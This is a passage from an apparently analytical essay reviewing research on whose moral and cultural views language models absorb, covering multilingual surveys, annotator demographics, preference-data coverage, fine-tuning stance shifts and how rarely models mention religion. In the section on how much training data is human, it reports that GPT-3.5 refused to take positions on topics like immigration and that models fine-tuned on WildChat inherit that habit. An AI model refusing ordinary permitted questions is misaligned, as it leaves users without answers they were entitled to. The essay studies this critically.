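The researchers also searched OLMo 2's open training corpus for the origin of that model's answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer (97% for English and 85% for Spanish). But the search finds only identical wording, so a Hindi phrase can match only a page that contains Hindi, and an English idea that the model has expressed in Hindi would go undetected. The matches therefore don't establish that each language has its own anchor. Only about 3% of the text in the English answers matched anything word for word, and Farid and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

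Other studies have tested how a model's answers change with the language of the prompt. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* reports that answers to the same prompt shift between independent and interdependent views of the self, and between analytic and holistic styles of thought. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral and civic judgments in several languages with national surveys. The judgments varied by language but didn't preserve the moral differences between countries, and they matched the surveys best for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. The two results are compatible, because a model can adopt a more interdependent tone in Chinese without reaching the verdicts that most Chinese people would.

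Text in one language can influence a model's answers in another, which complicates calculating a view's share of the corpus by adding up its texts in each language. Adding Hindi text might affect Hindi answers less than its share of the Hindi text suggests, and English answers more.

### Changing the developer

A country that dislikes the values of American models could train its own. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten models from Chinese companies with ten from American companies. They gave each model a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce or accepting a bribe can be justified, taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They compared the pattern of each model's answers with the patterns in Chinese and American participants' answers, using a measure on which identical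 patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

On both surveys, the American and Chinese models all resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap in similarity was 0.30, even though the researchers compared Chinese participants with answers the models gave in Chinese. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Using the participants' language and telling the model it was a national of their country each raised the similarity by about 0.04. Much of the gap came from a few topics. Like the American participants, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

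Part of the gap on the moral questionnaire may come from how it was measured. The average of the Chinese participants' answers was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, perhaps because Chinese participants varied more. However, Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned further toward Americans than this average did. The study included only two nationalities, so the models may be even closer to people from a third country, such as Sweden.

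The researchers can only speculate about the causes. Chinese developers may have trained on American models' output, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. These developers also need huge amounts of text, and English dominates what is available. Training a model to be harmless may also push it toward the American answers, because avoiding harm is close to the "care" items, which Americans rated much higher than Chinese participants did.

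The first two explanations support the argument against relying on anchoring, since they imply that a new developer who uses the same web and earlier models' output inherits the old anchor. The third does not, because it attributes the lean to fine-tuning. The models may instead accurately reflect Chinese text, but the people who write on the Chinese web may be more liberal than the survey's national sample. In that case, the coverage gap is within China, and a larger share of Chinese text wouldn't close it.

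### Learned views and default views

Survey answers like these raise the main objection to premise 3, that a model may have learned a view without volunteering it. A learned view is one that a model can state accurately, with its holders' reasons, when a prompt calls for it. A default view is one that it expresses when nobody has asked for a particular outlook. Similarly, a person who has studied Catholic teaching for years can explain it well and still give a secular answer when a friend asks for advice.

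A formula shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a model answers question $q$ by first settling on an outlook $g$ and then writing what someone with that outlook would write. The probability that it expresses view $v$ is

$$P(v\mid q)=\sum_g P(g\mid q)\,P(v\mid q,g)$$

The last factor describes what the model has learned about each outlook, and the weights $P(g\mid q)$ determine how much each outlook contributes to the default answers. Suppose a model gives the Hindu outlook a weight of 1% on a question about the dead, and mentions the duty of *shraddha* in 90% of the answers it writes from that outlook. The Hindu outlook then produces a mention of *shraddha* in only 0.9% of default answers. If the user mentions being Hindu, the weight rises to nearly 1 and *shraddha* appears in about 90% of answers. Real models don't keep a list of outlooks, but the formula separates what a model has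 learned about an outlook from how often it uses that outlook by default.

The strongest form of the objection is that the amount of text determines the last factor, while the proportions affect only the weights, which a user can change with a few words and a developer through fine-tuning. The effect of the skew in the corpus would then be real but easily changed, and tests of default answers would not show whether a moral tradition had survived in the model.

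The best evidence for the objection comes from studies that ask models to predict other people's judgments. Early results were poor. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, found that English-language models predicted moral norms across countries less accurately than they predicted English-speaking norms. Fine-tuning on survey data improved predictions across countries but worsened predictions of English-speaking norms.

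Newer models do much better. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about them step by step, and then rate how acceptable the behaviour is in that culture. For the 55 countries and 19 topics from the World Values Survey, the ratings of the best model, Claude 3 Opus, correlated at 0.90 with the survey averages, and those of GPT-4o at 0.89. The models tested date from 2020 to 2025, so current ones may do even better.

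A model that can predict what people in 55 countries think has learned more than its default answers show. But the correlation overstates how much it has learned about particular cultures. Some topics divide countries much less than others, and a model can score well by predicting that nearly everyone condemns terrorism and that many people accept divorce. If differences between topics made up half the variation in the survey, a model that predicted the worldwide average on each topic for every country would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

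Accuracy also varied by region. Averaged over the 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions (about 67% of the variation explained) and 0.61 for the others (about 37%), with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Models therefore predicted views less well in the regions that write less of the web, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the skew affects only the default. However, all the prompts were in English, which may have favoured Western countries.

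Predicting a survey average is also an easy test of whether a model has learned a view, because the surveys' results are online in tables and news reports. A model could predict from published poll results that most Egyptians disapprove of something, without having been trained on any Egyptian's reasons. A national average also doesn't show what minorities within a country think.

### Flattened differences

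Studies that ask models to adopt a national identity, rather than to predict what others think, report that much of the difference between cultures disappears. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave six models the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used and asked them to answer as people from 19 countries. Human answers on authority, loyalty and purity varied widely between countries, while Llama 3.1 8B's varied much less. For Mistral 7B, the role made no statistically significant difference on 34 of the 36 items.

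Münker concludes that models homogenize moral diversity, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave significantly different answers for different countries on all but two items. It also came closer to the human answers than the Qwen model ten times its size, so size alone doesn't explain which models flatten differences between countries.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that, across six cultural dimensions, models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of almost every scale. Using a country's own language usually improved the fit with that country's values. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with the World Values Survey, where countries' actual scores varied several times as much as the models' predictions. But the models it tested were already old and had fewer than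 a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models people use now.

Flattening is compatible with a correlation of 0.90 because correlation ignores scale. Suppose three countries rate an act at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and a model predicts −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The correlation is 1, although the predicted differences are only a quarter as large as the actual ones. A model could therefore rank societies correctly by strictness and still present a grave prohibition as mild disapproval.

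In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu propose that models' cultural knowledge is limited partly because how a model represents right and wrong conflicts with how it infers other cultures' norms. This matters for the objection because it suggests that a model's default views are not independent of the other views it has learned. If so, the default may influence how the model describes other cultures, and naming a culture would recover only part of what its members believe.

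The default also matters especially in a self-training loop, where models write training text for their successors. Unless developers ask for particular outlooks, that text consists largely of default answers. A view that a model has learned but doesn't give by default adds almost nothing to the text, so later models have to learn it from the human data alone, however well the present model could explain it.

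### Whether the surveys measure anything stable

Many of these results come from giving models questionnaires designed for people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the answers often depend more on the form of the question than on any lasting property of the model.

Researchers gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between one country's human answers and the average across countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

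In another test, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on several cultural dimensions, including long-term versus short-term orientation. Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. The original test had forced the model to choose. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose that option every time.

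They also tried to steer the models toward the opinions of 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With an optimized prompt, they were about twice as far. Part of the distance is probably an artefact of comparing a model's single choice with national averages, which tend to lie close together. But the large improvement from a better prompt suggests that a failed attempt at steering may reflect the prompt as much as what the model has learned.

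Two studies by overlapping teams illustrate the problem. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.50 between GPT-4o's ratings and the World Values Survey. *EvalMORAAL*, which had the model reason first and averaged five answers, reports 0.89. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.66, even though both studies used much the same method, comparing the probabilities that the model gives to opposite moral statements. At least one of the two Llama figures is therefore a poor measure of the model's moral knowledge.

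The objection weakens the studies of national roles most. A small model that gives the same number for 19 countries may have erased the differences between their views, or it may have failed to connect the role with the rating scale. In the comparison of Chinese and American models, the small effects of language, role and developer are also doubtful, since a different layout might have changed them. The overall lean toward American answers is more secure, because it appeared in models from many companies and centred on recognisable topics. But all the models were given a similar format, which could have pushed them in the same direction.

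For *EvalMORAAL*, the objection weakens the headline correlations more than the regional gap, because the researchers used the same prompts for Western and non-Western countries. The differences Farid and colleagues found between languages are probably too large to be caused by layout, but their cause remains unclear. The objection applies less to the results on reward models, because they held across dozens of wordings and also appeared in the base models' probabilities. Li and colleagues used no answer options, but they studied dinner and clothes rather than moral questions.

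Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such evaluations are worthless, and they allow that models may have stable preferences in narrower settings. But if the order of the options changes a model's verdict, the model has no single default on that question, and what users hear depends on how they ask. People who want advice about a dead parent seldom list options, so a questionnaire provides only indirect evidence about whether the reply will mention *shraddha*.

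## Whose judgments preference data records

Most of the evidence on skew so far concerns pretraining text, but what an assistant tells someone who has lost a parent also depends on preference data. The annotators who compare candidate answers may differ from the people who will use the assistant, and the answers may leave out views that some annotators would have chosen. A Hindu annotator who thinks a good answer should mention the rite of *shraddha* can't record that preference if none of the answers mentions it.

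### The annotators behind early datasets

Developers described their first annotators in some detail. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) gathers these descriptions from the public documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 English-speaking contractors. About 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's education. The annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, all lived in the United States. About 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) reports that there were 115 annotators and that 28 of them made most of the judgments.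 The dataset's roughly 169,000 comparisons were all in English.

These groups were small, young and highly educated, but OpenAI's was not mostly Western. Its contractors' backgrounds may still be a poor guide to whose values the data contains, because OpenAI chose them partly for how well their rankings agreed with its researchers' and then gave them detailed guidelines. A contractor in Manila who followed those guidelines may have recorded OpenAI's judgment more than her own. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so its data probably contains more of the workers' own values.

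Early preference data also influenced models at other companies. Meta used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, among other public datasets, to start training Llama 2's reward models while its own annotators were still producing comparisons. Anthropic had first trained its reward models on material from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, treating users' votes as the sign of preference. Pretraining filters had already used two of these sites as standards of good writing, so some of the same online communities influenced both the pretraining text and the preference judgments.

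### What developers no longer report

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank cite a survey by Chalkidis and write that major developers "virtually stopped" reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The survey covers documents up to August 2025, which fit this description with a few exceptions. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 described tests of annotators' writing and judgment, but not how many annotators there were or who they were. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, without specifying whether these include preference data. Anthropic disclosed that outside platforms recruit and manage its workers. Chalkidis found nothing further about OpenAI's annotators from GPT-4 onward, and nothing at all about those for Gemma or Qwen.

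A developer that publishes nothing may still have recruited widely. Anthropic, for example, reported adding some human feedback in other languages for Claude 2, but didn't say how much. Without fuller disclosure, outsiders can't test premise 2 on the preference data behind the most widely used models. They have to rely on public datasets, which may differ from what developers use.

Academic researchers have reported more about their annotation tasks over the same period, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The study used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers that appeared at major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. Researchers still often left out annotators' demographics, language proficiency and pay, especially in studies that evaluated models.

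The identity of human annotators also matters less when models judge the answers. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022, using a model to compare answers against a written list of principles that the company calls a constitution. Some of these principles draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encourage considering non-Western perspectives. A written principle can correct a skew among annotators, but the model's own default views may affect how it applies the principle.

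### PRISM

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, includes information about its annotators. About 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with language models, largely about topics on which values differ, and chose among the answers. The answers to each opening question came from a pool of 21 models. The dataset records each participant's choices separately, so researchers can compare groups of people instead of relying on one combined verdict.

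Zhang and colleagues call PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset before their own, but its coverage has large gaps. Only 1% of its 27,172 comparisons are in a language other than English. Its only samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity are from the United States and Britain, and they total 473 people. Its 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, which is far too few to represent a country, let alone a religious minority within it. And because only one person judged the answers to each prompt, PRISM can't be used to compare different people's judgments of the same answers.

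### What happens when judges disagree

Even when a group of annotators is representative, the judgments of a minority within it may not influence the assistant. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. Yet the major public datasets either use one annotator per example or reduce several judgments to a single consensus label.

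The usual reward model also tends to turn a modest majority into a large one. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer $y_1$, the difference in scores that best fits their choices is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this into the exact solution for preference training shows that training multiplies the assistant's odds of giving $y_1$ instead of $y_2$ by

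$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a secular answer to a grieving user and 30% prefer a religious one, and that the assistant starts out giving each half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds become 7 to 3, and the religious answer appears 30% of the time. At 0.1, a common setting for one method of preference training, the odds become about 4,800 to 1. If the developer records only the majority's choice, $p$ is 1 and the odds have no upper limit.

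Training seldom reaches this exact solution, so the effect is usually much smaller in practice. But the formula shows why recruiting annotators in proportion to the population isn't enough. At a low $\beta$, raising the religious minority from 10% of annotators to 30% would still leave the religious answer very rare, unless the developer trained the assistant to answer different users differently.

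It is also uncertain how many annotations reflect views people actually hold. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from the question's wording. Annotators can also understand the task differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean comforting.

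The researchers tested for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset for judging harm. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some apparent moral disagreement in preference data may therefore be noise, and so may some apparent majorities. But filtering for consistency could also remove some of the people a diverse sample was supposed to add, because someone working in a second language may give less consistent answers.

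### Which answers people can choose from

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. To learn these preferences, a developer samples several replies from a model and asks people to choose among them. If the model nearly always writes the secular reply, the data will contain almost no choices between a religious reply and a secular one, no matter who the annotators are.

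To find out how common this problem is, the researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security and tend to accompany distrust of outsiders, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, equality and having a say in decisions.

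The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative in age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four short answers. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On the traditional–secular dimension, a traditional choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, and a participant's score was the average. The other dimension was scored the same way.

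The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more or less secular than the balanced one, or more or less oriented toward self-expression. In English, nearly every model scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Of the human participants, 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

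The 41% figure probably makes the models look further from people than they are, because the human scores leave out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer. Participants chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned toward secular or self-expression values, which gave participants two options at that end. With the default included, scores shifted toward self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country remained on the survival side, and choices between traditional and secular values stayed balanced. The decline in the default's share from the United States to India is consistent with a skew toward American tastes, although translation quality could also have affected it.

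The survey also suggests that calling the skew Western is too simple. People within each of the five countries differed greatly, but the distribution of scores was similar from country to country. So on everyday requests, the default answers don't match what many people want, in the United States as well as in India. The researchers suggest that the countries looked alike because the prompts were not political. Questions about abortion or duties to the dead might divide them more.

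### Why sampling more answers doesn't help much

Developers usually create candidate answers by running the same prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four such answers. Averaged across models, 15% of the sets included at least one answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably increase the variety of values.

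If each answer independently has a probability $s$ of expressing a value, the probability that a set of four includes it is

$$1-(1-s)^4$$

If $s$ is the same for every prompt, coverage of 15% corresponds to an $s$ of about 4%, and coverage of 30% to about 8.5%. When $s$ is 4%, an annotator would need about 23 answers per prompt for 60% of sets to include a traditional one. In the earlier example, where a model mentions *shraddha* in 0.9% of its default answers, fewer than 4% of four-answer sets would include a mention of it.

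Zhang and colleagues added variety with far fewer resources by asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

They then tested whether the choice of candidates matters even when the judge is consistent. GPT-4o replaced the human annotators and picked the answer to each PRISM prompt that best expressed one assigned value, such as traditional values. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on its choices. When the candidates were independent samples, the fine-tuned models expressed the assigned value little better than the originals, even if the samples came from 21 different models. When one model had written deliberately varied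 candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

This is the clearest evidence that the candidates can matter independently of who judges them. Even a judge that always favoured traditional values could barely teach them to a model, because the sets seldom contained a clear example. The judge, GPT-4o, also scored the results, so the experiment depends on what it classifies as traditional. Its classifications matched the researchers' own labels about 86% of the time.

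Experiments by Christian and colleagues suggest that when human raters never see a view, the reward model's score for it comes partly from the base model's leanings. If so, human feedback would do least to correct the corpus's skew on the views that are rarest in the model's answers.

The results also support the opposing claim, that models learn minority views from limited text. "The issue is not that models lack knowledge of heterogeneous values," Zhang and colleagues write, but that their default behaviour favours certain ones. A single general instruction brought out traditional answers that were otherwise rare, so the models had evidently learned something about those values. How much they had learned is less clear. A reply that wishes the user strength from "your faith" counts as traditional, but writing it requires no knowledge of any particular religion. Even among the deliberately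 varied sets, 40% contained no traditional answer.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which makes disagreement visible in a way that PRISM doesn't. But none of the five countries is in Africa or East Asia, and none has a Muslim majority. The annotators also chose only among answers that a model produced when asked for diverse values, and those answers may not reflect a duty as specific as *shraddha*.

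### When a model acquires its stances

Supervised fine-tuning may do more than preference training to set a model's default views. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) selected 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and religion. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters and had them answer the questions at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

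Fine-tuning changed the models' stances early. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

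The difference matched the data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72% were neutral in WildChat, while 67% were supportive in Alpaca. This directly supports the idea behind premise 3, that the proportions of views in a model's training data influence its outputs. But these were fine-tuning examples, not pretraining text, and they changed the model's stance within a small fraction of one training stage. A developer could therefore use a fairly small dataset to replace a default that came from the corpus.

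Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two common preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using three algorithms. They describe the resulting changes as minimal to none, which somewhat understates them, since support for climate action rose by 27 points in one case. On most topics, though, the models largely kept the stances they had acquired in fine-tuning.

The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. An annotator who chooses between two neutral answers about immigration teaches the model which one reads better. To test this explanation, the researchers created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and then trained models to prefer one side or the other.

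With these pairs, preference training could change stances substantially. DPO, an algorithm that learns directly from pairs of answers, raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were labelled as preferred, and raised its opposition by 46 points when the labels were reversed. PPO, which uses a separate reward model and the penalty $\beta$, hardly changed the same model's stance on immigration. But it greatly changed another model's stances on some topics, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the algorithm.

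These experiments limit how much the make-up of the annotators can explain. If the two answers in most pairs don't differ morally, replacing American annotators with Indonesian ones would change the assistant's style more than its views. The calculation in which a 70% majority nearly eliminates a religious answer applies only when annotators choose between a religious answer and a secular one.

### How much of the data is human

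The results for WildChat and Alpaca also raise a problem for human-data anchoring, because models generated the answers in both. WildChat's answers come from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. For Alpaca, people wrote 175 sample tasks, from which an earlier OpenAI model generated roughly 52,000 instructions and answers. In UltraFeedback, models generated the answers and GPT-4 rated them. The table shows what people contributed to each dataset.

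| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US annotators | mostly models | US annotators |
| PRISM | participants | models | participants |
| Community Alignment | researchers and annotators | models | annotators |
| UltraFeedback | various sources | models | GPT-4 |
| WildChat | chatbot users | GPT-3.5 | no one |
| Alpaca | a model, from 175 human examples | the same model | no one |

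Models wrote most or all of the answers in every row of such data, and the assistant learns to imitate those answers. Fine-tuning on WildChat or Alpaca is therefore a step in a self-training loop, even if the base model learned only from human text. Describing the data as human feedback or real conversations is accurate for only some of the columns.

WildChat shows how an earlier model's habits can pass to a later one in this way. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of its neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals to take a position and 38% were balanced discussions. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5. A model trained on WildChat thus learns to avoid questions about immigration because OpenAI's model avoided them, not because the users who asked wanted no answer. Keeping WildChat in every later training mix would keep training new models to avoid questions as GPT-3.5 did.

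HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment are more human because people made the choices. But a choice among four answers contains much less information than a written answer. An annotator who would reject all four still has to pick one, and the dataset doesn't record the reply she would have written. Anthropic and Meta partly addressed this by letting some annotators edit an answer, which can add a view the model omitted.

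### Narrowing after pretraining

If assistants express a narrower range of views than people do, the corpus may lack variety, or post-training may remove variety that the base model had. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) offers a way to separate these explanations by comparing five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters each. Both models in a pair came from the same base model, but only one had been through preference training, so differences in pretraining text can't explain a difference between them.

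The researchers measured conceptual diversity, or how much individuals differ in the way they understand things. In one task, human participants had chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later chose again. If two people's choices for a word differ no more than one person's two choices do, everyone may share the same vague idea of the word. If each person is consistent but people differ from one another, they hold different ideas. The measure for a word is

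$$d_w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $S$ is the number of participants, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the difference between one person's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the difference between people's colours. Humans averaged 15.82. In a second task, participants judged which of two animals, or which of two American politicians, was more similar to a third, and a statistical model estimated whether they shared one concept or held several.

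*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that no model matched human diversity overall. To simulate a population, the researchers ran each model many times, either with more randomness or with prompts that described different people by race, gender, home town, age and job. On the colour task, models with preference training were no more diverse than their counterparts without it, except for the Gemma pair when the researchers varied the randomness. The few models that reached the human level on the similarity task had not been through preference training.

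The comparison suggests dividing the shortfall in two. Let $D_h$ be human diversity, $D_n$ that of a model without preference training, and $D_a$ that of its counterpart with it. Then

$$D_h - D_a = (D_h - D_n) + (D_n - D_a)$$

The second bracket, which is associated with preference training, was zero or positive in most of the experiments, so this training probably reduces diversity. But the first bracket was usually positive too, so much of the shortfall existed before preference training began.

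The corpus didn't necessarily cause the rest. Four of the five models without preference training had already been fine-tuned, often on machine-written answers, which could also have reduced their diversity. The fifth was a base model, but its counterpart, Llama-Chat, had been through both fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of each stage. The way people were simulated may also have contributed. Adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompts increased diversity more than describing different people did, which suggests that the models couldn't realistically represent individual differences.

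The study has two further limits as evidence about moral views. Four of the five preference-trained models learned from AI feedback, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of human judges. People can also associate different colours with "obligation" while agreeing entirely about what they owe their parents.

The results from Bhatia and colleagues are closer to moral questions. They show that fine-tuning can change a base model's stance on immigration within hours of training or less, with no change to the pretraining corpus. A fuller test would measure the same moral views in the corpus, the base model, the fine-tuned model and the finished assistant. If most of the narrowing happened after pretraining, keeping more human text in the pretraining mix would do little to prevent it, and developers would need to change both the answers they use for fine-tuning and the answers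 they ask people to judge.

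## Religion as a test case

Religion makes it easier to compare people's beliefs with models' outputs, because censuses and surveys record how many people identify with each faith. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) combines more than 2,700 such sources and estimates that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020.

| Group | Share of world population, 2020 |
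|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% |
| Muslims | 25.6% |
| No religion | 24.2% |
| Hindus | 14.9% |
| Buddhists | 4.1% |
| Other religions | 2.2% |
| Jews | 0.2% |

China has 1.3 billion of the 1.9 billion people with no religion, so outside China only about one person in ten is unaffiliated. The proportion is much higher in several countries that publish a lot of English text, at 30% in the United States and at least 40% in Britain and Australia. Pew also finds that richer, more educated countries tend to have lower rates of religious affiliation. A corpus weighted toward those countries therefore probably under-represents religious people. It may also give a dated picture of Christianity, because sub-Saharan Africa now has a larger share of the world's Christians than Europe (30.7% versus 22.3%), but very few web pages have African addresses.

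Affiliation is only a rough guide to moral views. Some Hindus reject *shraddha*, and many Japanese people who report no religion still make offerings to their ancestors. The studies below also compare models' answers with people's answers, not with a training corpus, so they can't show how much of any shortfall was already in the training text.

### How often models mention religion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether models mention religion when the user hasn't. Their AllFaith benchmark has 150 questions about ethics and personal life, such as how to practise forgiveness or whether friends may lie to each other. The researchers built it in five steps:

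1. Extract about 1.2 million possible questions from users' messages in WildChat.
2. Have a Qwen model keep those for which religion would very likely be an important part of a strong answer, but which don't mention religion themselves. About 4,500 remained.
3. Have GPT-5 filter them again and translate them into English, leaving about 1,100.
4. Select 205 by hand and add 138 from religious and academic partners, for a total of 343.
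5. Keep the 150 with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers.

Each of 27 models answered each question once, and a Gemini model judged the answers. An answer scored 1 if it mentioned a religious idea, practice or leader, and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.084, or about 340 of the 4,050 answers. Most models scored near 0.1, but xAI's Grok 4.20 was an outlier.

The judge may have been stricter than this description suggests. When one user asked about having made many mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 suggested apologising to the people affected and, in serious cases, talking to a therapist, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor. The paper presents this answer as having no religious content.

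The researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect answers to refer to religion. Each rated ten of the 343 questions from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Ratings averaged about 3 ("maybe") and varied little between categories. Participants who were more religious gave higher ratings, but non-religious participants also gave moderate ones. KSL's *How does AI feel about faith?*, a news report from Utah, describes the survey as showing that most people expect religious perspectives, which is a stronger claim than an average of "maybe".

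The survey measured whether people expect religion to come up in a conversation between two ordinary people, so it doesn't show that they want it in a chatbot's answers. Someone might expect a neighbour to mention God but prefer that a chatbot didn't. All the participants also lived in one country, which is more religious than Britain and less religious than Nigeria.

### What the benchmark's score can support

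The figure of 0.084 can't be used to estimate how often models mention religion in moral advice, because the researchers chose the questions on which models fell furthest short. If models had mentioned religion in 40% of their answers to the other 193 questions, for example, the average over all 343 would have been about 26%. Most questions also had only 32 or 33 human ratings, so picking the largest mismatches favours questions whose ratings came out high by chance.

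The correlation over all 343 questions avoids this last round of selection. It was 0.257, so people's expectations account for only about 7% of the variation in how much models mentioned religion. This is better evidence that models don't bring up religion where people expect it, although the average ratings were so close to 3 that there was little variation for models to match.

Leaving out religion also seems reasonable for some of the 150 questions. When asked "How old is the universe?", GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years. Wingate and colleagues object that this answer omits creation narratives, but many religious people would be satisfied with it.

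The paper contradicts itself about grief. Its abstract and discussion say that models mentioned religion least on subjects including grief, and most on subjects including abstract questions about death and truth. But its results section reports higher scores for grief and lower ones for questions of meaning and purpose. The two accounts name the categories differently, so they may rely on different versions of the data. Only ten of the 150 questions concern grief and supporting others, so a single question could raise that category's score by 0.1 if every model mentioned religion in answering it. The results therefore do not establish that models treat religion as philosophy and neglect it as practical help.

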